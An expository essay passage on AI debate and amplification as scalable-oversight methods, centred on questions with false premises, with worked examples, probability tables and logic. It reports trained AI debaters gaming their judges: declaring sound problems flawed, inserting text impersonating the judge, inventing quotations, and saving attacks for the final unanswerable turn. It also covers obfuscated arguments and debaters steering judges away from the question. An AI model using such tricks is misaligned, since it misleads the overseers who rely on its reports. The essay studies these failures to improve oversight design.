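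A judge who is asked for the better answer doesn't have to choose between Russell's and Strawson's accounts of false presuppositions. If someone asks whether wear caused the pump to fail, and it didn't fail, "There was no failure" is clearly a better answer than "yes" or "no". But a debater has to be free to give that answer. If the only options are "the pump" and "the valve", one may well be better, perhaps because the pump was older, and the comparison then hides that both are wrong.

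The later rules also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which point the next round would examine. If neither was willing, the debate ended. The rule was meant to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, but it would also penalise challenging the question being debated. A small deduction deters very little. If it were worth 2 per cent of a win and failure had no other penalty, an evenly matched debater would still make any challenge with more than a 4 per cent chance of success.

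### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Another trick was to change the meaning of a word halfway through the debate. In one physics problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which does displace more water than before, or the ice and the air together, whose total displacement stays the same. The argument needs both meanings. The debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, and switch to the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the spill.

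Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The opponent takes a copy of the debater, saved just after it made the statement, and asks it a short question: does "the iceberg" include the air? The copy cannot tell which step the opponent plans to attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says "the ice alone", the opponent attacks the conclusion that water spills over. If it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The opponent may ask about ten times and choose which reply to quote.

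If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. People can't save copies of themselves for cross-examination, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate answers the same question as the debater, and the opposing team wins if it can tell which answer is the teammate's.

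Debaters can also use cross-examination to establish in advance what they agree on. The valve's debater could ask the copy of the pump's debater, "Did the pump fail, or did something switch it off?" If the copy admitted that something had switched it off, the judge would take that as true, and the rule about agreement would for once help the manager. But the copy has also been assigned the pump, so it has the same reason as the original to deny the facts, even though it doesn't know how the debate went.

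The rules also treat an objection to a question as a possible evasion. Barnes and colleagues give "the claim is framed in the wrong way" as an example of a non-committal answer. A debater who says this about a claim should not be able to rely on the claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier reply. This is fair, because a debater who thinks "the pump's failure" is a misleading phrase shouldn't build an argument on it.

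In their iceberg example, the copy might refuse to answer or say that neither suggested meaning is right. The honest debater should then try rephrasing the question, and afterwards quote the reply as evidence of evasion. This rule is sensible when one debater is honest and the other is dishonest, but a judge trained on many such debates could learn to distrust the answer "neither" even when it is correct.

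A designer could separate the two cases by requiring anyone who rejects a question to say what is true instead. An opponent can't check a bare complaint that the question is badly framed, but everyone can check the log if the debater claims that the controller switched the pump off.

### How competitive debaters attack the topic

Students in American policy debate have argued about badly chosen questions for decades. The affirmative team defends a plan meant to carry out a resolution announced in advance. The negative team can win without showing that the plan would fail. Suppose the resolution is "The factory should buy cheaper equipment" and the affirmative proposes leasing a cheaper pump.

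- In a topicality argument, the negative says that the plan falls outside the resolution, since leasing is not buying. If the judge agrees, the affirmative normally loses, however good the plan is.
- A counterplan is a rival proposal, such as replacing the controller. The negative has to show that the judge must choose between the two, because the affirmative can reply that the factory should do both.
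- A kritik (the German spelling of "critique") attacks an assumption behind the plan or the resolution, for example that price matters more than reliability. The teams then usually argue about how much weight the judge should give to the assumption.

These arguments deal with unclear wording, missing options and bad premises, and any one of them can win the round. Teams also risk little by trying them. Judges rarely punish a team for a topicality argument that fails, so the team mainly loses speaking time. If that lowers an evenly matched team's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent, making a challenge improves its odds whenever the challenge has more than a 9 per cent chance of success. We should therefore expect teams to attack the topic often, even when nothing is wrong with it.

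Former debaters confirm this in their replies to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a proposal posted in May 2026. Ethan Elasky, who led the study in which a critic could agree with a proposer, wrote that in the most competitive formats the resolution "often isn't even debated". David Africa, who won a major tournament in another style, described debaters misusing phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. The proposal's author called the plans, counterplans, kritiks and topicality arguments of policy debate "ridiculous", and added that every debater they had met would say the same. These are a few people's recollections, not a count of rounds, but they had good reason to speak well of debate.

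The proposal focuses mainly on the order of speeches and doesn't recommend that AI systems copy these arguments. Policy debate begins with long "constructive" speeches, each followed by three minutes of cross-examination. During this stage, the teams can also dispute the framing and the standard the judge should use. Shorter rebuttals follow, in which speakers may not introduce new arguments. The affirmative speaks first and last. The author hoped these rules would stop AI critics from saving their best objection for the final turn.

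Under the ban on new arguments, a debater would have to challenge a faulty question early, while the other side could still answer. But the debater arguing for the pump might learn about the controller only when the opponent quoted the log in a rebuttal. Elasky suggested requiring debaters to make every argument in their first speech unless it responds directly to something new, which handles this case better.

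Elasky otherwise doubted that studying human debate formats further would help much. If each side has to set out its whole case at the start, debate can only settle questions whose full argument is short enough to write down, but AI debate is meant in theory to handle arguments far too long for that.

### What critics learn in training

In the summer of 2026, two teams published experiments in which a critic was rewarded for finding fault. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of favourable votes, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the team also trained one Alice without a critic and another on the correct answers.

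At its peak, Alice's accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one and 77.3 per cent with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last figures. The critic's effect later in training matters more than this two-point gain. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as training went on, while the judge approved more and more of the solutions.

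When trained without a critic, Alice learned tricks that earned high rewards for wrong answers, such as declaring the problem flawed or inserting text that impersonated the judge. Training with a critic made Alice declare problems flawed less often, but it still happened occasionally. Bob learned to quibble about a problem's wording, for example over whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These objections rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two, and each vote was worth an eighth of the reward. Bob earned nothing extra by conceding, so a failed quibble left Bob no worse off.

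The team did not plant faulty problems, and Alice's instructions included the line "All questions are solvable." The experiment therefore provides evidence about false rejections but hardly any about correct ones. It shows that a model can learn to reject a sound question when the judge rewards the rejection.

Telling Bob to be fair made no lasting difference. One prompt described Bob as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end rarely did and behaved just like a Bob told to attack. A designer can't rely on a prompt that tells debaters to challenge only faulty questions if the reward favours challenging every question.

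Two other results matter for the design of the challenge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The team had to impose limits of between 50 and 150 words, which left Bob less room to explain a subtle error and may be too short to explain why a question is faulty. When the team weakened the judge, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge, so the side that wants to keep the question should always get a reply.

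Kenton and colleagues also tried using the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Training worked reasonably well when Bob only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but Bob was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So even a debater with the right incentives may have trouble getting the judge to accept a correct challenge. Early trials that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which is another reason not to expect much from a "neither" verdict that only splits the points.

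The critics went further in the second experiment, reported by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. The proposer and critic were copies of a Qwen model, and a smaller Llama model judged their debates about competition mathematics. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training than it did without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic first said that a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

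Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and gave the critic the last word. They suggest simultaneous final statements, or a large penalty, similar to the fine for failed challenges, when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. They present their published results, which come from one random seed, as an illustration. They do not mention any faulty problems.

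Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in Kenton's main experiment, where the judge still performed well. That judge was a more capable model, and Bob had a strict word limit. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

A fixed critic could not learn these habits. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping those that scored best. Improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, and additional rounds made the judge harder to exploit. A designer might therefore leave the critic untrained and instruct it to look for false premises and missing options.

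Kenton's team, however, found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic. Choosing among a model's outputs can only find behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Training can produce new behaviour, so a proposer in training may discover tricks that a fixed critic never catches. Elasky and colleagues let their critic win by agreeing with the proposer, so it does not need to invent objections. They did not train on their debates, so nobody knows yet whether their critic would stay honest under training pressure.

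### Removing the contest

Debaters would have no reason to hide a shared mistake if neither could lose by admitting it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI experts who disagree look for the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them. In each of up to five turns, an expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, and a weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

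The team used 620 cases from difficult multiple-choice tests in which exactly one of the two experts was right. On average, judges were correct 62.1 per cent of the time with this protocol and 49.2 per cent with a debate in which neither expert could change position. Judges who read two independent explanations were correct 57.0 per cent of the time, so the debates did worse than no interaction. The protocol's advantage over debate was largest with weak judges, and debate did slightly better with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so the results provide little evidence about dishonest experts.

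The team selected only cases in which one expert was right, so it excluded questions where neither was. The protocol also has no way to handle such questions. Two experts who disagreed about whether the pump or the valve had failed might well discover that both parts were working, and might even identify the crux as "Was it one of these two?" But each could still only keep their own wrong answer or switch to the other expert's.

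The protocol could easily include a third move, in which an expert withdraws both answers and says what is wrong with the question. Experts would lose no points for making it, so the threshold that discourages debaters would disappear. The danger is that a judge may defer to the experts when they agree. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the experts' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, including the many in which that answer was wrong. A judge like this would almost certainly reject a sound question if both experts wrongly called it faulty.

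## Judging the claim that the question is wrong

Once debaters can gain by rejecting a question, the judge has to tell sound rejections from evasions. Suppose the manager asks, "Why did the pump fail on Tuesday?" and a debater replies that the premise is false. The debater may mean that the controller switched off a healthy pump, or that the pump burned out a few minutes after midnight, on Wednesday. By Belnap and Steel's test, both replies expose a false presupposition. But the second is an evasion, because the manager wants to know what broke the pump, and the date doesn't change the answer.

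The judge therefore has to decide whether the alleged fault is real and whether it matters. To test the second, the judge can correct the fault and see whether there is still a question to answer. If only the date was wrong, "Why did the pump fail on Wednesday?" is as good a question as the original, and the judge can fairly expect the debater who brought up the date to answer it. If the pump never failed, there is nothing left to answer, and the manager needs to ask about the controller instead. A judge who knows little about pumps can still make this check, especially if the judge is also the person who asked the question.

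### How often an accepted rejection is right

If faulty questions are rare, most of the rejections that even a fairly good judge accepts will be wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions are faulty and that a debater rejects the question in every debate, as we should expect when failed challenges carry no penalty. The judge accepts 80 per cent of correct rejections and 10 per cent of wrong ones. In 1,000 debates, the judge accepts 40 of the 50 correct rejections and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 30 per cent of the accepted rejections are correct. If 30 per cent of questions were faulty, the same judge would accept 240 correct rejections and 70 wrong ones, and about 77 per cent of the accepted rejections would be correct.

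Writing the earlier formula for screening questions as odds makes it easier to see what drives the result. With *p* again the share of faulty questions, and *h* and *f* now the shares of sound and unsound rejections that the judge accepts, the odds that an accepted rejection is right are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *h* / *f*.

In the first example, the odds that a rejection of the question is sound start at 1 to 19. The judge's acceptance multiplies those odds by 8, to 8 to 19, so about 30 per cent of accepted rejections are sound. Accepting every sound rejection would raise that share only to 34 per cent, while halving the rate of false acceptances would raise it to 46 per cent. A designer who can improve only one of these rates should usually reduce false acceptances.

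Penalties for failed challenges help in the same way, by discouraging debaters from rejecting sound questions. The table shows the case where debaters still reject every faulty question and the judge is no better than before.

| Share of questions that are faulty | Debaters reject every sound question | Debaters reject half of them | Debaters reject one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 46% | 68% |
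| 10% | 47% | 64% | 82% |
| 30% | 77% | 87% | 94% |

These acceptance rates are only illustrative, since none of the debate experiments described so far measured them. A judge trained only on carefully selected sound questions, like those in the experiments, would learn to reject every claim that a question is wrong. This flaw would not show until someone asked a question with a false premise, such as why a pump failed when it had not.

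An accepted rejection is then only a reason to investigate, like an objection from a screening model. Investigating 135 rejections to find the 40 sound ones takes little work if each requires only reading the controller's log, but a lot if each requires taking the machinery apart.

### When a useful reply beats an answer

A judge who accepts a debater's claim that the question is wrong rewards the debater for not answering it. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman argues that a judge who cares about consequences will find it hard to reward only this kind of non-answer. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to make a global catastrophe less likely and argues that the world will be better off if he wins.

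The judge's instructions are to pick the better answer to the question. But the verdict also trains the debaters, and the judge may want to encourage more replies like Bob's. The judge is then deciding which verdict would do the most good, which has little to do with the original question. Bob could begin with "4" and then add his plan. If the rules limit the length of answers, though, every word about a trivial question leaves less room for something important.

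Collman expects debaters to move towards this gradually as they become more capable, first clarifying questions, then adjusting and extending them, and finally ignoring them. Developers could then no longer steer the training by choosing what to ask. Nor could they protect it by asking only questions on which they trust the judge, because a dishonest debater could change the subject to whatever the judge is most gullible about, which might be a plan to save the world.

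One commenter objected that the judge can use both replies, whichever one wins. The judge could name 4 as the correct answer and still act on Bob's plan. Collman replied with an example in which the judge, the debaters and the people asking the questions are all in a burning building, and the question is what time to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire, and Bob says one o'clock would be best. Everyone can escape even if Bob wins, but the judge picks Alice so that debaters will keep mentioning fires.

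The commenter also pointed out that if rewarding such replies is harmful, a sensible judge would know this and refuse to reward them, so the problem would arise only when debaters manipulate the judge. Collman agreed that manipulation is what makes it a problem, but answered that the justified exceptions make the unjustified ones harder to detect. If honest debaters sometimes have good reason not to answer, a failure to answer is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong. The same difficulty arises when debaters reject a question as faulty, and the arithmetic above shows how large it can be.

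The argument about the training signal also no longer applies once training is over. Collman thinks capable debaters who knew this would go back to answering questions, while another commenter thought the habit of not answering might persist. Collman is almost certain of his conclusion for perfect debaters but less sure how much it matters in practice. In the experiments with stories and mathematics problems, debaters had nothing more valuable to offer than an answer, so those results are little evidence for or against his conclusion.

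Collman considers several remedies, and each has a cost:

- Developers could throw away the output of any debate that a human judges, and show users only the output of debates judged by a model that predicts human verdicts. A human judge could then no longer spread Bob's plan by choosing it, but could still choose it for its effect on training.
- They could look for a judge who always follows the rules. A capable debater might talk this person out of it, and someone so rigid may be a poor judge of other things, such as whether an answer is too dangerous to publish.
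- They could add a third AI system to argue for following the rules. But if a reliably persuasive argument for this existed, the debaters would expect it and answer the question anyway.
- They could use only AI judges, designed to serve human values within set limits. Collman thinks this may be necessary but does not know how to do it.

Restricting debaters to fixed answers would solve the problem in practice, because Bob's plan would not be on the list. But Collman warns that this may be unsafe when the only safe reply is "to point out some misunderstanding inherent in our question". The manager's question about the pump and the valve is such a case.

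A designer could compromise by permitting one more reply, "The question is faulty," with a short explanation that must be about the question itself. An explanation about the controller would qualify, but one about Bob's plan or the fire would not, so debaters would need another way to raise an alarm about the fire. They would have no reason to raise an alarm that earned no points, but if alarms did earn points, the judge would again have to decide which ones deserved them.

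### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

So far, the debater who rejects the question has been able to say what is wrong with it. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument or approach is wrong and can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It appeared in OpenAI's physics debates after the team had dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does and cites a test that can show this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no such factor below *X* and that it has none from *X* upwards. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and that takes far too much work. The honest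 debater can only say, "One of these is wrong, and I don't know which." A dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument that is correct.

A debater can defend any false claim *F* by choosing a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserting both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. Each can then be defended by two more claims, and exactly one of those four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

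The RSA argument looks suspicious, so an honest debater could probably warn the judge about it. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and the team could apparently construct one for every problem it was studying. An expert might sense that an argument was dishonest. The debaters could then argue about that suspicion, but the expert may be unable to explain the reasons for it step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but have only that experience to support the feeling.

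Objections to a framing often come from experience, before anyone has checked the evidence. An engineer who has seen many shutdowns may hear "Was it the pump or the valve?" and feel sure that the fault is elsewhere before anyone has opened the controller's log. An AI model trained on maintenance records could have the same kind of knowledge. But the judge hears only that one debater objects to the question, and a debater with a weak case would object too.

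Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution, in which the debater who doubts an argument does not have to find the mistake. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
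4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something a human can judge.

If neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, Bob wins. He can give each of the 1,024 claims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and Alice cannot show that any of these figures is unreasonable. But together, these small doubts add up to enough to reject the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

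An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main one. A chain of a thousand steps that must all hold is unstable. A program that has passed many overlapping tests has a stable argument in its favour, because the argument still holds if one test proves unreliable. Alice needs only one stable argument, but for some true claims she may be unable to find any, and she will lose when defending those. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. A version from July 2026 corrects a mistake in the definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

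The theorem covers yes-or-no questions that have a right answer, so applying it to faulty questions is an extrapolation. Suppose Alice claims that wear made the pump fail, and one of her smaller claims is that the pump failed. Bob can give that smaller claim a low probability without knowing anything about the controller, and Alice then has to defend it. This works only if the premise is among the claims Bob assesses.

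A debater who says the question is faulty is also making a claim, and so takes Alice's role. A debater whose only argument is "my experience tells me so" will lose even when right, because that argument can't be split into smaller claims. The debater has a better chance with several separate signs that the pump was healthy, such as a normal temperature, no unusual vibration and a record of similar shutdowns that turned out to be control faults. The argument is stable if the judge would still accept its conclusion after discarding any one of these signs. Experts whose knowledge can't be broken down this way still have no remedy.

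### Judges who already believe the premise

The manager who asks why the pump failed already believes that it did. Two studies tested whether debate can correct judges who start with a mistaken belief. The questions in these studies were sound, but the judges' mistaken beliefs worked much like false premises.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, about half of the judges started with a false belief about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, one of which fitted the false belief. For supersonic aircraft, one statement said that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market, and the other said that it had only supported exploratory research. The debaters had to argue in line with the general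 belief behind their statement, so the one defending the truth was in effect challenging the judge's premise.

Human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. This is a real gain, although random guessing would be right half the time. A single AI consultant made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). Confident verdicts were more reliable, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

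AI judges gained much less. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, debate significantly helped only one of the five large commercial models, GPT-5.2, and made all three small open models less accurate. When the researchers instructed judges to hold false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent correct after debate and GPT-5.2 from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The prompt told these judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so they may have been following instructions rather than weighing evidence.

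The small models' poor results fit a finding in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. A designer who replaces the manager with a cheap AI judge should expect it to be worse at giving up a false premise.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a consultant. Sceptics improved from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate, but they also improved with a consultant, and the difference between the two methods was not significant. The clearest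 evidence that debate beats consultancy therefore comes from the judges whose general beliefs were already sound.

Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected themselves in 61.5 per cent of debates when they had little confidence in it, but in only 33.3 per cent when they were very confident. Rahman and colleagues did better with AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs, which were right 78.5 per cent of the time. This conflicts with the weak results for AI judges in the later study. The two teams used different models, subjects and ways of creating the beliefs, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a judge who believes the pump failed.

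Debaters can also introduce false premises. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used long-windedness, jargon, early anchoring or logical fallacies. The fallacies included false dilemmas, which leave out options, and begging the question, which assumes the point in dispute.

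The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimated effect of fallacies alone was 7.1 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge beforehand, so ordinary attempts at the same tricks would probably work less well. Even truthful debaters have some of this power. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate can reach a correct verdict while its debaters frame the evidence selectively.

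### Planning for errors that judges share

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, and UK AISI's safety case sketch also treats such errors as a weak point of debate. Consulting more judges will not help if every available judge believes that any stopped pump has failed.

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, look for a protocol that works even though humans give some wrong answers and nobody knows which. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions *x*, drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to a human, Bob can replace the human's answer with his own. He can mark only a limited share:

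Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any such share of the answers. If her case against the pump depends on people's belief that the pump failed, Bob can defeat her by overwriting that one answer, without proving the belief false. *R* would be too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest using a saved copy of Bob, which can be run on any question to see whether it would mark it. Random sampling would check that the copy does not mark too many questions.

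The rule protects the manager from a false premise but, as a commenter pointed out, it can also defeat true answers that depend on a narrow set of facts. If ε is 1 per cent and questions about this pump make up less than 1 per cent of all questions, Bob can overwrite every answer about the pump. Alice then loses even if the pump did burn out.

Someone also has to choose ε, which is hard when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method gives about as much protection as the system can have while still making progress, which may be less than developers need.

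The choice of questions in μ matters just as much. People may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions a debate ends on. Hilton and Irving point out that these could be strange questions, almost all of which fall within that 1 per cent. For example, a dishonest debater who learns that managers always confuse stopped pumps with failed ones will steer debates towards stopped pumps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, training pressure leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

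Another approach is to use several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this danger. The possible gain is large. The table uses the earlier case in which 5 per cent of questions are faulty and every debate contains a rejection, and assumes that the three jurors make their mistakes independently.

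| Who must accept the rejection | Sound rejections accepted | Unsound rejections accepted | Accepted rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| At least two of three jurors | 89.6% | 2.8% | 63% |
| All three jurors | 51.2% | 0.1% | 96% |

Real jurors are rarely independent. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. If the errors of *K* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the paper's formula for the variance of their vote implies that they are worth about

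*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two, a loss on the scale announced in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

A majority vote can even make things worse. If a common false belief leads each juror to accept a sound rejection of the question only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent jurors will accept it 35 per cent of the time. The designer therefore needs some jurors who do not share the asker's belief, such as a control engineer alongside two mechanics.

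The first experiments with debate juries gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* combined the votes of several human judges and found that accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, or 65.3 per cent with votes weighted by confidence. For AI judges, going from three jurors to seven brought no significant improvement. When most jurors were copies of one model with the same false belief, the majority kept the error.

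Letting AI jurors discuss the case helped only when the jury was diverse. In seven-member juries built from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In three-member juries of copies of one model, outnumbered jurors gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy further. The one juror who sees that the pump never failed may well be outnumbered, so a designer should record each juror's vote and reasons before any discussion, and have someone check the log even if only one juror agrees that the question is wrong.

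## Breaking a question into parts without carrying its mistake along

Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent who might gain by exposing a faulty question. Most of the workers who answer the sub-questions also never learn how their answers will be used.

Suppose the manager asks an amplification system, "Was it the pump or the valve?" The expert at the top knows that worn pumps of this make shake before they stop, so the expert asks an assistant, "Did the log record any vibration before the shutdown?" The expert plans to blame the pump if the answer is yes and the valve if it is no. The assistant finds some vibration in the log, from a nearby conveyor belt, and truthfully answers "yes". The system blames the pump, although the controller caused the shutdown.

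The sub-question was sound and the answer was true, but the rule for turning that answer into a verdict was wrong, and nobody had asked the assistant about the rule. If the log had recorded no vibration, the system would have blamed the valve, though neither the valve nor the pump was at fault.

### When one question follows from another

Logicians have worked out what makes a step like the expert's a reasonable one. Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, calls the relation between the two questions erotetic implication, from the Greek word for a question. Let *Q* be the original question and *Q*₁ the sub-question, and let d*Q* and d*Q*₁ be their sets of direct answers. *X* is the set of statements that the person splitting the question relies on, which we can call the joining premises. *Q* implies *Q*₁ on the basis of *X* if two conditions hold:

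1. If *Q* has a true answer and the joining premises are true, *Q*₁ has a true answer too. In symbols, for every *A* in d*Q*, *X* ∪ {*A*} ‖= d*Q*₁.
2. Every answer to *Q*₁ narrows down the answers to *Q*. In symbols, for every *B* in d*Q*₁ there is a set *Y*, containing at least one but not all of the answers in d*Q*, such that *X* ∪ {*B*} ‖= *Y*.

The sign ‖= means that if everything on its left is true, at least one sentence on its right is true. The second condition excludes useless sub-questions. If we want to know whether Andrew left for Chicago or New York, asking whether he left for the US does not help, because "yes" leaves both cities open.

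The vibration question meets both conditions. *P* stands for "It was the pump", *V* for "It was the valve" and *L* for "The log recorded vibration". The joining premises are *L* → *P* and ¬*L* → *V*. Either *L* or ¬*L* is always true, so the first condition holds. Given these premises, *L* leaves only *P* and ¬*L* leaves only *V*, so the second holds. Wiśniewski lists the general form of this step among examples of valid steps.

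A valid step can still start from a false premise. If the controller was at fault, *P* and *V* are both false. The log did record vibration, so *L* → *P* is false. If it had recorded none, ¬*L* → *V* would have been false instead. The two halves of the joining rule cannot both be true here, because together they entail that the pump or the valve was at fault. The expert has therefore repeated the manager's false premise in the rule, although neither half states it.

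The same thing happens in any valid decomposition. If none of the answers offered for *Q* is true, then either a joining premise is false or the sub-question *Q*₁ has no true answer. Suppose instead that all the joining premises are true and *Q*₁ has a true answer *B*. By the second condition, at least one answer in *Y* is then true. But every answer in *Y* is also an answer to *Q*, so *Q* has a true answer, which contradicts the assumption.

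We can extend the argument to a whole tree by starting at the top and following the true answer to each sub-question. If every sub-question we reached had a true answer and every joining premise were true, every conclusion would be true, including the final answer to *Q*. So if none of the answers offered for *Q* is true, any valid decomposition of *Q* must contain a sub-question with no true answer or a false joining premise, however good the workers are.

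Wiśniewski also proves a more reassuring result, the Golden Path Theorem. If the original question has a true answer and the initial premises are true, at least one path through a well-formed tree of sub-questions contains only sound questions and true statements and ends in a true answer. The theorem does not apply if the original question has no true answer, and the guarantees for debate have a similar limit.

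### Where a designer should look

A designer can look for a fault in the possible answers to each sub-question and in the premises that join the sub-questions. Wiśniewski (2017), in *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, calls a question "safe" if it must have a true answer whatever the facts are. "Did the log record any vibration?" is safe as long as "no" means only that the log recorded none. If every sub-question in a tree is safe, a fault of this kind must be in the joining premises, and the workers will not find it by answering the expert's sub-questions.

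A different split can help a worker notice the fault. In Wiśniewski's example, the question is whether Andrew, Dorothy or Paul let the cat in. The premises are that Andrew let it in if and only if it is black, and that Dorothy or Paul let it in if and only if it is grey. The sub-question is whether the cat is black or grey. If a neighbour let it in instead, and the premises are true, the cat must be some other colour, which a worker can see by looking at it.

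The factory's expert could do the same. Suppose the pump was at fault if and only if its motor overheated, and the valve if and only if the pressure dropped. The expert can then ask, "Did the motor overheat or did the pressure drop?" With the controller at fault, neither happened, and a worker reading the log will notice that the question has no true answer. A question that can turn out to have no true answer may therefore reveal a mistake higher up better than a yes-or-no question, even though yes-or-no questions look safer. This works only if the worker may answer "neither" and the premises hold in both directions.

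The logic does not catch the mistake in "Which cheaper pump should we buy?" That question may have a true answer, and so may all of its sub-questions about prices, flow rates and delivery times. Even if those answers and every joining premise are true, the factory will still shut down again.

### Why a warning may never reach the top

The workers might notice the fault anyway. The one checking the log for vibration could see the controller's stop command two lines down, but someone who knows only the sub-question has no reason to think the command matters. One critic of decomposition compared ordinary thinking to a meeting where people sit quietly until somebody proposes an idea they have already tried, and then speak up. In a decomposition, each person presents a report and leaves before hearing the proposal.

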